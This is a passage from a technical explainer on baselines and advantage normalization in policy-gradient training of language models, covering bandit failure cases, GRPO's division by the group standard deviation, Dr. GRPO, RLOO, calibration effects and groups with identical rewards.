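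This speed becomes a risk with sampled updates because the natural update lacks the factor 1 − π(a), which shrinks the ordinary update as π(a) approaches 1. For a sampled action, the natural update instead approaches α (r(a) − b) and stays near that size.

### Two arms and a baseline of −1

Chung and colleagues' simplest bandit problem has two actions, with fixed rewards of 1 and 0. Subtracting a baseline of −1 gives them weights of 2 and 1, so the update raises the probability of whichever action was sampled.

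The experiment ran 100 trials of 200 steps at each of three step sizes. The policy settled on the worse arm in 5% of trials at the smallest step size, 14% at the middle one and 22% at the largest. A proof also shows that this failure has a positive probability for any fixed negative baseline and any fixed positive step size.

As with linear reward-inaction, the policy can get stuck on the worse arm forever if the better arm's probability falls fast enough during a run of draws of the worse arm. Suppose the better arm's probability starts at 1/2 and halves after each draw of the worse arm. The chance of never drawing the better arm is then 1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × …, which converges to about 0.29. If the probability falls more slowly, as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the chance is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × …, which converges to zero. With a negative baseline, the natural update lowers the probability at least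 exponentially fast during such a run, so there is some chance that the policy never tries the better arm again.

High variance alone doesn't explain this. When the two arms are equally likely, b* is 0.5, so baselines of −1 and 2 give the same variance. Both produce the same two equally likely steps: the better arm's logit either rises by 4α or falls by 2α relative to the other's. With a baseline of −1, it rises when the better arm is drawn and falls when the worse arm is drawn. With a baseline of 2, the reverse happens.

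Chung and colleagues analyzed baselines that stay at a fixed distance from b* as the policy changes. If the baseline is more than 1 below b*, the policy can get stuck on the worse arm. If the baseline is within 1 of b* on either side, the policy converges to the better arm. If the baseline is 1 or more above b*, the better arm's logit eventually exceeds any given level, but it is not guaranteed to stay above that level.

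### When the minimum-variance baseline fails

Their three-armed bandit, with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, shows that even b* can be too low. They started the policy with a probability of about 0.6% on the best arm, 12% on the second-best and 88% on the worst, and did 15 runs of natural-gradient updates with each baseline. With b* − 0.5, policies quickly became almost deterministic, and some settled on the second-best arm. Some runs with b* also settled there. All 15 runs reached the best arm with b* + 0.5, which has the same variance as b* − 0.5, and so did all 15 with the average reward as the baseline.

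They also prove that the policy can fail with b* when it starts from equal probabilities. At that point b* is about 0.57, so drawing the second-best arm, worth 0.7, gives it a weight of +0.13. As this arm becomes more likely, its score function shrinks and its reward counts for less in b*. The baseline therefore falls toward 0.5, the average of the other two rewards, and the arm's weight rises toward 0.2. If the baseline is the average reward instead, it approaches 0.7 and the arm's weight approaches zero.

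Any fixed baseline between the best and second-best rewards, such as 0.85, guarantees convergence to the best arm in this problem, despite its larger variance. Every draw then makes the best arm more likely, either directly or by lowering another arm's probability. Chung and colleagues conclude that giving good actions positive weights and bad ones negative weights matters most. Nobody knows the two highest rewards in advance, but when a checker returns only 1 or 0, any baseline strictly between 0 and 1 gives correct responses a positive weight and incorrect ones a negative weight.

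The failures depend on the starting point and the step size. In the experiments, b* and the average reward both did very well when the three-armed policy started from equal probabilities, although the proof shows that b* can still fail. Smaller step sizes reduced the differences between baselines.

A similar pattern appeared in a 10 × 10 grid of four rooms with goals worth 0.3, 0.6 and 1, where the best goal was farthest from the start. With a baseline 1 below b*, the natural-gradient policy got stuck and reached no goal within the time limit. With higher baselines, the policy earned more reward and stayed more varied, but it didn't fully converge to the best route.

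### What the average reward changes

Mei, Chung and colleagues explain why the average reward works as a baseline for natural gradients. Without a baseline, if all rewards are positive, every draw raises the sampled action's logit. The policy can then settle permanently on bad actions, even when the scores have no noise.

Subtracting the average reward limits how fast the policy can concentrate on one action. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the size of an action's advantage is at most 1 − π(a), because a highly probable action largely determines the average. Suppose the third action in the running example reached a probability of 0.99 and the other two shared the rest equally. Its weight when drawn would be 0.4 without a baseline, but −0.0015 after subtracting the average reward of 0.4015. If one action is drawn t times in a row, the combined probability of the others therefore falls no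 faster than about 1/t, as with the ordinary softmax update.

The variance of the natural-gradient update grows without limit as the policy approaches certainty, whether or not the program subtracts the average reward as a baseline. Mei, Chung and colleagues therefore conclude that this baseline prevents failure by making the updates less aggressive, not by reducing their variance.

With this baseline and noise-free rewards, they prove that no step lowers the expected reward, whatever the constant step size. The natural update changes only the sampled action's logit, so the other actions keep their relative proportions. If the sampled action is above average, the others are below average as a group, and it takes probability from them. If it is below average, the reverse happens. In the running example with a step size of 1, the expected reward rises from 0.45 to 0.511, 0.680 or 0.452, depending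 on which action is drawn. The ordinary update with the same baseline lowered it slightly in one of the three cases.

### Noisy scores

This guarantee fails when the same action can receive different scores. Suppose the best action's expected reward is still 0.9, but on one occasion it scores only 0.3. With the baseline at 0.45, its weight is −0.15, so an ordinary update with a step size of 1 lowers its probability from 0.300 to 0.266, and a natural one lowers it to 0.206. Similarly, a bad action can become more likely after an unusually high score.

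If the errors average to zero for each action, they don't change the average update, but they increase the variance of the updates. In the running example, errors with a standard deviation of 0.3 add 0.62 × 0.3², or about 0.056, to the ordinary update's variance. This is about twice the 0.026 that remains after subtracting the average reward. No baseline can remove this added variance, because a baseline can't depend on the random error in the current score, but using more samples per update reduces it.

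A reward model normally gives the same response the same score every time, so when the whole response is treated as the action, the reward for that action doesn't vary. The reward for choosing an individual token still varies, because it also depends on the tokens that come later. For example, a response with a good opening step may score 0 because of a later arithmetic mistake. Taking more samples doesn't correct a consistent error in the reward model, and the policy will learn to exploit it.

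When rewards are noisy, Mei, Chung and colleagues guarantee progress only on average, and only if the step size shrinks. Their rule makes the step size proportional to π(a) |r(a) − J|, which gets smaller as the policy converges. In the running example, if scores lie between −1 and 1, the rule allows a step size of about 0.017 when the best action is drawn. Under this rule, the policy converges to the best action with probability 1, and the gap between its expected reward and the best possible one shrinks at a rate of 1/t.

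Convergence can still be very slow. In one simulation, the best of 20 actions had an expected reward of 0.97, but each draw gave a reward of either −2.03 or 3.97. The policy started with a probability of 0.88 on an action with an expected reward of 0.95 and took about 8 million updates to move away from it. The method also requires the true expected rewards of the policy and the sampled action, which a real training program doesn't have.

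### The ordinary softmax update

The proven failures all concern natural gradients. Chung and colleagues show that the ordinary update on two arms converges to the better arm with any bounded baseline, as long as the step size shrinks at a suitable rate. In their experiments, this update could still stay near a bad policy for a long time when the baseline was negative. In the four-room grid, shifting b* up or down by the same fixed amount made little difference to ordinary updates. When they scaled the shifts to the size of the updates, the higher baseline kept the policy more varied but lowered its returns.

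Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2023) proved in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* that the ordinary softmax update converges to the best action with probability 1, even with noisy rewards and no baseline. The result holds for any finite number of actions with different expected rewards, as long as the step size is constant and small enough. The gap to the best expected reward shrinks at a rate of 1/t, where t is the number of updates.

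The policy changes more slowly as it nears certainty. This keeps it sampling other actions and makes the noise in its updates shrink as less progress remains. Convergence here doesn't require a baseline, but a baseline narrows the range of the weights, which allows larger steps and improves the constants in the bounds.

The step size in their proof is very small, about 0.0002 for the running example with rewards between −1 and 1. *Small steps no more* later removed this restriction. In its simulations with four actions and noisy rewards, all ten runs converged at step sizes of 1 and 10. But after a million updates, one run in ten was still far from the best action at a step size of 100, and three in ten were at 1,000.

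The starting point also matters. Mei, Zhong and colleagues prove that on some problems, the time spent near a bad policy is at least inversely proportional to the best action's initial probability. In their simulations with ten actions, where the best action started with a probability of 0.03 or 0.02, a running-average baseline did worse than no baseline. They attribute this to the baseline settling near the reward of a common, mediocre action, so that the best action gained less each time the policy drew it. This can't be the whole explanation, because without a baseline the best action also loses more whenever the policy draws another action with a positive reward, and the average update from any given policy is the same with or without a baseline.

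These results apply to policies with a separate logit for each action. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) extends convergence at any constant step size to policies whose actions share parameters. Each logit is a weighted sum of the action's fixed features, which must meet certain conditions. A language model's features, however, change as it learns. Adam also rescales the steps, which can partly cancel the shrinking of updates that keeps an ordinary softmax policy from committing too early.

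## Scoring each response against its group

The training program has to estimate the policy's average reward on a prompt before using it as a baseline. PPO does this with a value model, while GRPO uses the mean reward of a group of responses to the prompt. GRPO subtracts that mean from each response's reward, then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Subtracting the mean causes little trouble, but the division changes how much each prompt counts and, when scores depend on chance, can make the policy prefer a worse answer.

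### The group mean in place of a value model

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, gives two reasons for doing without a value model. A value model takes extra memory and compute, and it is hard to train one to predict accurately at every token when the reward model usually scores only the finished response.

In a group of G responses, the advantage of response i, with reward R_i, is

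A_i = (R_i − μ) / σ

where μ is the mean of the group's rewards and σ is their standard deviation:

σ = √[(1/G) Σ_j (R_j − μ)²]

Every token in the response gets this same advantage. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64, and many later runs use 8 or 16.

Suppose the policy from the running example draws its first action twice and the other two once each. The rewards are 0.2, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4, with a mean of 0.425 and a standard deviation of 0.286. The advantages are −0.79 for each draw of the first action, +1.66 for the second action and −0.09 for the third.

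Adding 100 to all four rewards wouldn't change these advantages, and neither would multiplying all four by 10. This is useful because reward-model scores have no fixed zero point or spread. It also means rewards a few hundredths apart can give advantages as large as those from rewards several points apart.

### Leaving a response out of its own baseline

The group mean breaks the rule that a baseline must not depend on the response it applies to, because μ includes R_i. A leave-one-out baseline follows the rule by averaging only the other G − 1 rewards:

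b_i = Σ_{j≠i} R_j / (G − 1)

RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out) uses R_i − b_i as the advantage. The policy samples the responses independently, so b_i is independent of response i, and the average update is exactly the gradient.

The group mean gives almost the same result. The rewards in the group add up to R_i + (G − 1) b_i, so

R_i − μ = R_i − [R_i + (G − 1) b_i] / G = (G − 1)/G × (R_i − b_i)

Bay and Yearick (2026) prove this relation in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, and *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives the same algebra. Each reward adds R_i/G to its own baseline, which cancels part of its own weight. The average update points in exactly the right direction but is too short, by an eighth in groups of eight and by half in groups of two. The factor is the same for every prompt, so a larger step size makes up for it.

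### The update when rewards are 0 or 1

Suppose an automatic checker marks k of the G responses correct. Then μ = k/G and σ = √(k(G − k)) / G. A correct response has an advantage of (1 − k/G)/σ, and an incorrect one has −(k/G)/σ.

Let s̄₊ be the average of ∇log π over the correct responses, and s̄₋ the average over the incorrect ones. The prompt's update is the mean of A_i ∇log π over the whole group:

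g = (1/G) [k × (1 − k/G)/σ × s̄₊ − (G − k) × (k/G)/σ × s̄₋]

Both terms have the coefficient k(G − k)/(G²σ). Since k(G − k)/G² is σ², that coefficient is σ²/σ, or simply σ:

g = σ (s̄₊ − s̄₋)

Bay and Yearick call this the group-standard-deviation identity. It holds for any model and any group that contains both correct and incorrect responses. If all the rewards are equal, the group produces no update. Without the division, the multiplier is σ² instead of σ.

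With eight responses, two of them correct, μ is 0.25 and σ is 0.433. Each correct response has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each incorrect one has −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. The advantages of the two correct responses sum to 3.46, and those of the six incorrect ones sum to −3.46. Dividing 3.46 by 8 gives the multiplier of 0.433. Without dividing by σ, the advantages are +0.75 and −0.25, and the multiplier is 0.1875.

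| Correct, out of 8 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if incorrect | Multiplier with division | Multiplier without | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.331 | 0.109 | 3.0 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.433 | 0.188 | 2.3 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 2.0 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 | 0.433 | 0.188 | 2.3 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.331 | 0.109 | 3.0 |

Suppose a checker accepts only the second action of the earlier three-action policy, and a group of eight contains the first action four times and the other two twice each. The difference s̄₊ − s̄₋ is then −0.667 for the first logit, +1 for the second and −0.333 for the third. With a step size of 1, GRPO changes the logits by −0.289, +0.433 and −0.144, which raises the second action's probability from 0.300 to 0.458. Without the division by the standard deviation, the changes are −0.125, +0.188 and −0.063, and the probability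 rises to 0.365. Within one group, the two updates always have the same direction, because the division multiplies every advantage by the same positive number.

Bay and Yearick describe σ as the length of the update. This is exactly true in their one-parameter examples, where s̄₊ − s̄₋ always has length 1. In a large model, the length of that difference also depends on the split, because averaging only one or two responses leaves more noise. If the eight score functions were equally long and at right angles, GRPO's update would have the same length for every mixed group. The identity therefore describes a prompt's average contribution better than it describes the size of a single update.

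### Dr. GRPO and the weight of each prompt

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, proposed a variant called Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right") that skips dividing by σ. They objected that σ is small when a question's rewards are almost all 0 or almost all 1, so dividing by it gives very hard and very easy questions extra weight. Normalizing advantages is common in reinforcement learning, but it is usually done with one standard deviation for the whole batch, which doesn't change the questions' relative weights.

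Dr. GRPO also removes a division by response length. GRPO averages over the tokens of each response before it averages over responses. If two responses have the same advantage, a token in a 1,000-token response therefore gets a tenth of the weight of a token in a 100-token response. Liu and colleagues argue that this favors short correct answers and long incorrect ones, since each token in a long incorrect answer receives a weak penalty.

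They offer this as a partial explanation for why responses grew longer during the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model. Many people had read that growth as a sign of better reasoning. With Dr. GRPO, incorrect responses no longer kept getting longer, and reasoning performance did not drop. Because the variant removes both divisions, this result is only weak evidence about the effect of dividing by σ.

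Dividing by σ narrows the relative gap between evenly contested and nearly decided prompts, but the evenly contested ones still get more weight. With the division, a 7–1 group has a multiplier of 0.331, compared with 0.5 for an even split. Without it, the multipliers are 0.109 and 0.25. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, claims instead that GRPO puts the most emphasis on nearly decided prompts, such as a 7–1 split, and very little on evenly contested ones. The one odd response in a 7–1 group does get a large advantage, 2.65 in size, but the other seven get only 0.38 each.

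### The objective behind the division

Averaging over many groups shows what the updates are climbing toward. Let p be the policy's success rate on a prompt. In a large group, μ is close to p and σ is close to √(p(1 − p)). Without the division, the average update is close to ∇p, so training maximizes the success rate averaged over prompts. With it, the average update is close to

∇p / √(p(1 − p)) = ∇ [2 arcsin √p]

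since the derivative of 2 arcsin √p is 1/√(p(1 − p)). Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, derive this result along with an exact version for finite groups. Their version includes the small constant ε that programs often add to σ to avoid dividing by zero. As ε grows, the objective moves back toward the plain success rate.

GRPO's arcsine objective is steepest at success rates near 0 and 1. Raising the success rate on a hard prompt from 1% to 2% adds 0.083 to the objective, about four times the 0.020 added by going from 50% to 51%. Going from 98% to 99% adds the same amount as going from 1% to 2%.

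Dividing by other quantities gives other objectives. Davis and Recht show that dividing by the variance makes the objective approximately the log odds, and that training only on the correct responses makes it approximately log p. MaxRL, which *Listwise Policy Optimization* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares with GRPO, divides by the group mean, which also gives log p in large groups.

| Divisor | Objective for large groups | Value of a small gain at p = 5% | At 50% | At 95% |
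|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | p | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| σ | 2 arcsin √p | 4.6 | 2 | 4.6 |
| μ | log p | 20 | 2 | 1.05 |
| σ² | log [p/(1 − p)] | 21 | 4 | 21 |

All four objectives rise with p. A model that could answer every prompt correctly would maximize all of them, and with a single prompt, maximizing any of them is the same problem. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of the curved objectives to the plain success rate. They compare the choice to one between two standard loss functions for classification, where the better one depends on the task. The choice matters when improving on one prompt lowers the success rate on another, or when training stops before the model has learned everything it could.

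The curve also complicates the KL penalty. If the program subtracts the penalty from the rewards before normalizing them, σ divides the penalty too, so the same β restrains the policy more strongly on some prompts than on others. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this changes the objective whenever the penalty varies within a group. *DeepSeekMath* added the penalty to the loss instead of subtracting it from the rewards.

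### How strong the tilt is in practice

With small groups, dividing by σ favors hard and easy prompts much less than the arcsine formula suggests. With two or three responses per group, every mixed group has the same σ, so the division only changes the step size. With eight, 1/σ ranges from 2.0 to 3.0, so the division scales up one mixed group's update by at most 1.5 times as much as another's.

When each prompt has one parameter, s̄₊ − s̄₋ is 1. Averaged over all possible groups of eight, the multiplier at a 5% success rate is 0.117 with the division and 0.042 without it, a ratio of 2.8. At a 50% success rate, it is 0.464 with the division and 0.219 without it, a ratio of 2.1. The division therefore raises the weight of the 5% prompt relative to the 50% prompt by a factor of 1.3, compared with 2.3 in very large groups.

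Bay and Yearick estimated the effect for a realistic mix of problems using Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 math problems, each with a success rate from 64 attempts by Llama-3.1-8B. They measured the share of the total update that comes from problems with success rates below 10% or above 90%. According to the large-group formulas, this share was 13.9% without the division and 24.7% with it. In a simulation with groups of eight, the figures were 14.3% and 17.0%.

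That simulation ran 150 training steps on 6,000 prompts, each with its own single parameter. On the quarter of prompts that were hardest at the start, the average success rate reached 99% with division by σ and 88% without it. Part of the gap may come from larger steps, since σ is never above 0.5 and dividing by it at least doubles every update.

Measurements from a language model's training fit the modest estimate. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) reports that in groups of eight, 1/σ averaged 2.84 on the hardest prompts, 17% higher than the 2.43 on easy ones. A bigger difference came from how often a prompt produced a mixed group.

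### A bias within mixed groups

*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) finds that, for hard prompts, advantages computed without dividing by σ are too low on average in mixed groups. The paper also reports that the average error over all groups is zero, so this finding does not contradict the result that centering leaves the direction of the average update intact.

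An example with two responses per group and a 10% success rate shows how both statements can be true. The true advantage of a correct response is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, and that of an incorrect one is 0 − 0.1 = −0.1. In a group with one correct and one incorrect response, the mean reward is 0.5, so the estimated advantages are +0.5 and −0.5.

| Group | Chance | Average estimate | Average true advantage | Error |
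|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both incorrect | 0.81 | 0 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| One of each | 0.18 | 0 | +0.4 | −0.4 |
| Both correct | 0.01 | 0 | +0.9 | −0.9 |

Weighted by their chances, the errors are +0.081, −0.072 and −0.009, which add up to zero. In the mixed groups alone, the error is −0.4, and a correct response scores +0.5 when it should score +0.9. Yang and colleagues prove that correct responses in mixed groups score too low at any group size when the success rate is below 50%, and that incorrect responses to easy prompts get too small a penalty.

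Their conclusion that the policy learns too little from hard prompts doesn't follow. If the prompt has a single parameter and a success rate of 0.1, the true gradient is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. A mixed group contributes 0.25 and occurs 18% of the time, so the average update is 0.045. This is half the gradient, as the factor (G − 1)/G requires for two responses, and the ratio is the same at any other success rate. Within mixed groups, the update of 0.25 is larger than the gradient because correct responses make up half of the responses instead of a tenth, which more than offsets their having too little weight.

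Dividing by σ doesn't correct the individual advantages either. In the example, it turns +0.5 into +1, while dividing the true advantage by the true standard deviation would give 0.9/0.3 = 3. Yang and colleagues propose adjusting the weights based on each prompt's estimated difficulty, and report better results on five mathematics benchmarks. Those gains are evidence that extra weight on hard prompts can help, but not that centering had limited the policy's performance.

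### When the division favors a worse answer

When a checker gives each response a fixed mark of 0 or 1, only correct responses can have positive weights, so the division can't favor incorrect answers. Davis and Recht show that the average update is then a positive multiple of ∇p, where p is the success rate on the prompt, so a small enough step raises p.

Fixed scores from a reward model are nearly as safe. If one response's reward rises while the rest of the group stays the same, its normalized advantage never falls, so a better-scoring response gets at least as much weight on average as a worse one. Qu and colleagues analyze each update as a first step toward a target distribution over the group's responses. In their analysis, dividing by the group's standard deviation makes the target favor higher-scoring responses more strongly without changing the ranking. If two of eight responses are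 correct, the target gives that pair 48% of the probability without the division and 77% with it.

The ranking can change when the score depends on chance. Suppose a question has a 70% chance of turning out "yes", and the policy has to state that probability. The reward is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome, so answering 70% has the best average score. In a group of two responses, one says 70% and the other says 99%.

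| Outcome | Chance | Reward for 70% | Reward for 99% | Advantage of 99%, no division | Advantage of 99%, with division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.7 | −0.36 | −0.01 | +0.17 | +1 |
| No | 0.3 | −1.20 | −4.61 | −1.70 | −1 |
| Average | | −0.61 | −1.39 | −0.39 | +0.40 |

The overconfident 99% answer is worse on average, but dividing by σ turns its average advantage from negative to positive. Before the division, the answer gains a little when the outcome is "yes" and loses a lot when it is "no". Dividing by σ makes the gain and the loss equally large, so the average is positive because "yes" is more common.

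### Overconfidence in trained models

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found this effect in two experiments. They measured it by the expected calibration error, which is the average gap, across ten bins of predictions, between the predicted probability and how often the event occurred. The error is zero if events always happen as often as predicted, so that those given a 70% probability happen 70% of the time.

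The first experiment used 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories, each with its own random chance of a "yes". The policy was a table of logits for 99 possible answers, from 1% to 99%, in each category. With GRPO, the policy ended up answering 99% for every category with a true chance above one half and 1% for every category below it, giving a calibration error of 0.239. Without the division, GRPO's error was 0.002. RLOO's error was also 0.002, and PPO's was 0.005.

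In the second experiment, the language model Qwen3-4B predicted whether switching off a gene would strongly affect some feature of a cell. The outcomes came from a real laboratory screen. The model trained with four responses per question and was tested on gene changes it hadn't seen.

| Method | Calibration error, artificial data | Calibration error, gene data | Accuracy, gene data |
|---|---|---|---|
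| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 67% |

Accuracy hardly differed, because it depends only on whether the prediction is above or below 50%. A developer who tracked accuracy alone would have missed the problem.

Bereket and Leskovec also explain how the overconfidence builds up. When the policy spreads its answers evenly, the normalized advantages are close to the true ones. As the policy concentrates on answers above 50%, the rewards within a group vary more when the outcome is "no" than when it is "yes". The division then shrinks the penalty for overconfidence more than the reward for it, which pushes the policy's answers higher and makes the imbalance worse.

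Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, extended the analysis to questions with several possible outcomes. For large groups, they show that each outcome's true probability q(k) is in effect replaced by a number proportional to

q(k) / (σ_k + ε)

where σ_k is the standard deviation of the policy's scores if outcome k occurs. If the scores vary three times as much under "no" as under "yes", and ε is negligible, a true chance of 70% becomes 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.1), or 87.5%. As the policy moves toward that figure, the standard deviations and the target move too. With more than two outcomes, the distortion can also flatten the distribution or shift probability between outcomes.

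They tested the division on GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model trained to search news articles and forecast real events. For each of two scoring rules that reward honest probabilities, they compared otherwise identical training runs with and without the division. Under both rules, the runs with the division gave steadily worse probabilities as training went on, while the accuracy of the top choice stayed about the same. The probabilities were too extreme, as in the smaller experiments, so the effect isn't limited to artificial tasks or small models.

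### The case for dividing

Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, defend the division as a way of adapting the step size to each prompt. A step can be longer where the slope changes more slowly. They prove that the slope's rate of change for a prompt has an upper limit proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the prompt's success rate. This limit is about 5.3 times lower at a success rate of 5% than at 50%, so the prompt at 5% can take a longer step. Dividing by the true standard deviation lengthens its step by a factor of 2.3 relative to that of the prompt at 50%.

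Their proof that this speeds up learning assumes exact gradients, a single correct answer to each prompt, logits that are weighted sums of fixed features, and prompts that don't affect one another. Under those conditions, GRPO has a better guaranteed rate than the update without division by σ if σ averages less than 0.4 over prompts and training steps. This compares only guarantees, so the actual speeds could differ. In their measurements, the gradients of different prompts were nearly independent at the start of training but less so later.

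They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on grade-school problems from the GSM8K dataset, with three runs per method. Final accuracy was highest with the division by each group's own σ:

| Method | GSM8K, easy | GSM8K, hard | MATH, level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each group's own σ | 97.2% | 87.1% | 58.3% |
| One σ for the whole batch | 96.1% | 85.3% | 55.7% |
| No division | 95.1% | 84.2% | 54.1% |

All three methods used the learning rate that worked best for the undivided version, so poor tuning of that version doesn't explain the result. The methods performed alike for the first 100 steps, then diverged as success rates varied more across prompts.

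With the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B, three runs per method showed no clear difference between the methods. Accuracy on the training problems was 85.9% with each group's σ, 85.4% with one σ per batch and 86.1% with no division, and each figure varied by about 0.6 points between runs. The model already solved 68% of these problems before training, so few prompts still produced mixed groups, and those groups had similar success rates. In another experiment, on harder problems with the same model, dividing by σ scored about 6 points higher on questions from the AMC competitions, but each method was run only once.

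Ge and colleagues point out that groups of eight limit the reweighting to a factor of 1.5, and that the AdamW optimizer largely cancels any scaling common to all prompts. Both were also true for the smaller model, where the division did help. Ge and colleagues attribute the different results to how many prompts were still unsolved and how much their difficulty varied. This is plausible, but the two experiments also used different data and batch sizes.

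The step-size argument and the arcsine objective describe the same operation. If the model can eventually solve every prompt, taking longer steps on hard and easy prompts doesn't change the best solution and may help the model reach it sooner. But if improving on some prompts makes the model worse on others, the longer steps favor those hard and easy prompts at the expense of the rest. Neither account justifies dividing by the standard deviation when an answer's outcome depends on chance, because the division then changes which answer is best.

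### Versions in recent use

Some published training runs from 2026 keep the division, and others omit it. Ye and colleagues left it out of their main forecasting system, following two earlier forecasting projects. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) also omits it, after a test on Llama3.1-8B-Instruct in which removing it raised the score for faithfully expressed uncertainty by 0.06 on average. The experiments in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* and the new method of Yao and colleagues kept the division. *What Broke & Why* presents Dr. GRPO, RLOO and DAPO as the main alternatives to the original algorithm. DAPO keeps the division but discards groups whose rewards are all equal.

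Dropping the division can also help on tasks with checkable answers. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) trained models on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, and found that dividing by the standard deviation generally lowered final performance. Ge and colleagues found gains from dividing on GSM8K, so knowing that a task has checkable answers isn't enough to predict which version will do better.

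## Groups in which every response gets the same reward

When every response in a group gets the same reward, GRPO gives each one an advantage of zero. Bay and Yearick call such a group silent. A silent group adds nothing to the reward part of the update, even though generating it takes as much compute as generating any other group.

### Why the advantages are zero

If every response earns the reward c, the group mean μ is also c, so R_i − μ is zero for each response, whatever the value of c. Eight correct solutions with a reward of 1 give the same eight zeros as eight gibberish responses with a reward of 0. The difference is also zero with RLOO's leave-one-out baseline, since the average of the other seven rewards is c.

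GRPO then divides by σ, which is also zero, and 0/0 is undefined. *ExTra* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard convention of setting the advantage to zero. Programs that add a small constant ε to σ need no special rule, because 0/ε is zero.

The policy may still change when every response in a group gets the same reward. If the loss includes a KL penalty, the penalty's gradient doesn't depend on the advantages, and Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *EP-GRPO* that it alone guides the update on such a group. It pulls the policy back toward the reference policy. If the policy has learned to solve a problem every time, the reward term doesn't offset that pull until a group contains a wrong answer. Updates from other prompts in the batch also change the shared parameters.

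A prompt can still be useful for training when every response in its group gets the same reward. The gradient of the expected reward is guaranteed to be zero only if every response the policy could produce earns the same reward. If the policy succeeds on a prompt 5% of the time, the gradient is usually not zero, but a group of eight responses often contains no successes.

### Equal rewards without a group baseline

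By contrast, using raw scores as weights can change the policy even when every response gets the same reward. Suppose all three actions in the running example earn a reward of 1, and the step size is 1. Drawing the first action changes the logits by +0.5, −0.3 and −0.2 and raises its probability from 0.500 to 0.681. Drawing the second action instead raises its probability from 0.300 to 0.564. The logit changes average to zero across possible draws, but no single update is zero, so the policy drifts at random among equally good responses.

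The size of this drift depends on the average squared size of the score function, which is 0.62 in this example. After T single-draw updates with step size α and reward c, the logits are typically about α c √(0.62 T) from where they started, as long as the policy hasn't changed much. With α at 0.01 and c at 1, that is about 0.8 after 10,000 updates. If rewards differ between responses, the logits also change systematically, and this change grows in proportion to T, so it eventually exceeds the drift.

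The drift also depends on where the scores' zero point is. On a prompt that the policy never solves, raw rewards of 0 change nothing, while raw rewards of −1 make every sampled response less likely. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives wrong answers a reward of −1. Subtracting the group mean removes the effect of the zero point.

A learned value model can also produce non-zero advantages from equal rewards. Suppose PPO's value model predicts 0.6 for a prompt and all eight responses earn 1. If the program subtracts the prediction from the final reward, each response gets an advantage of +0.4. If the policy succeeds 60% of the time, the prediction is right, and the chance of eight successes out of eight was 1.7%. If the policy always succeeds, the prediction is wrong, and the update causes the same random drift as a raw reward of 0.4. This drift fades as the value model learns to predict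 1.

Predicting the reward partway through a response can give its tokens different advantages. If the predicted reward for a two-token response rises from 0.6 to 0.9 after the first token and the actual reward is 1, the first token's advantage is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and the second's is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1.

### How often groups are silent

Suppose the policy solves a prompt with probability p and the program samples G responses independently. All of them are correct with probability p^G, and all are incorrect with probability (1 − p)^G. Both can't happen at once, so the probabilities add:

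P(silent) = p^G + (1 − p)^G

If eight responses each have a 5% chance of success, the chance that all eight fail is 0.95⁸, or 66%, and the chance that all eight succeed is negligible. At 50%, each of these chances is 1/256, for a total of 0.8%.

| Success rate | 8 responses | 16 responses | 64 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% or 99% | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 5% or 95% | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 10% or 90% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
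| 25% or 75% | 10% | 1% | under 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.8% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

The average success rate on a dataset is a poor predictor of the share of groups in which every response gets the same reward. If a policy always solves half the prompts and never solves the other half, its average success rate is 50%, but the responses within each group all get the same reward.

Bay and Yearick applied the formula to the success rates in Big-Math and found that every response would get the same reward in 44% of groups of eight. The figure is 59% for groups of four and 17% for groups of 64. Drawing groups of eight directly from the recorded attempts gave a similar figure, 43%. They say that 11.2% of the problems would produce identical rewards at any group size, because Llama-3.1-8B solved them in all or none of its 64 attempts. That claim is too strong, since a problem with a 1% success rate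 has a 53% chance of going unsolved in 64 attempts.

In a simulated training run, the formula matched, with an R² of 0.999, the measured share of groups in which every response got the same reward. This mainly checks the arithmetic, because the simulation draws independent responses with known success rates, as the formula assumes. In the run, the share rose toward one as the policy mastered more prompts.

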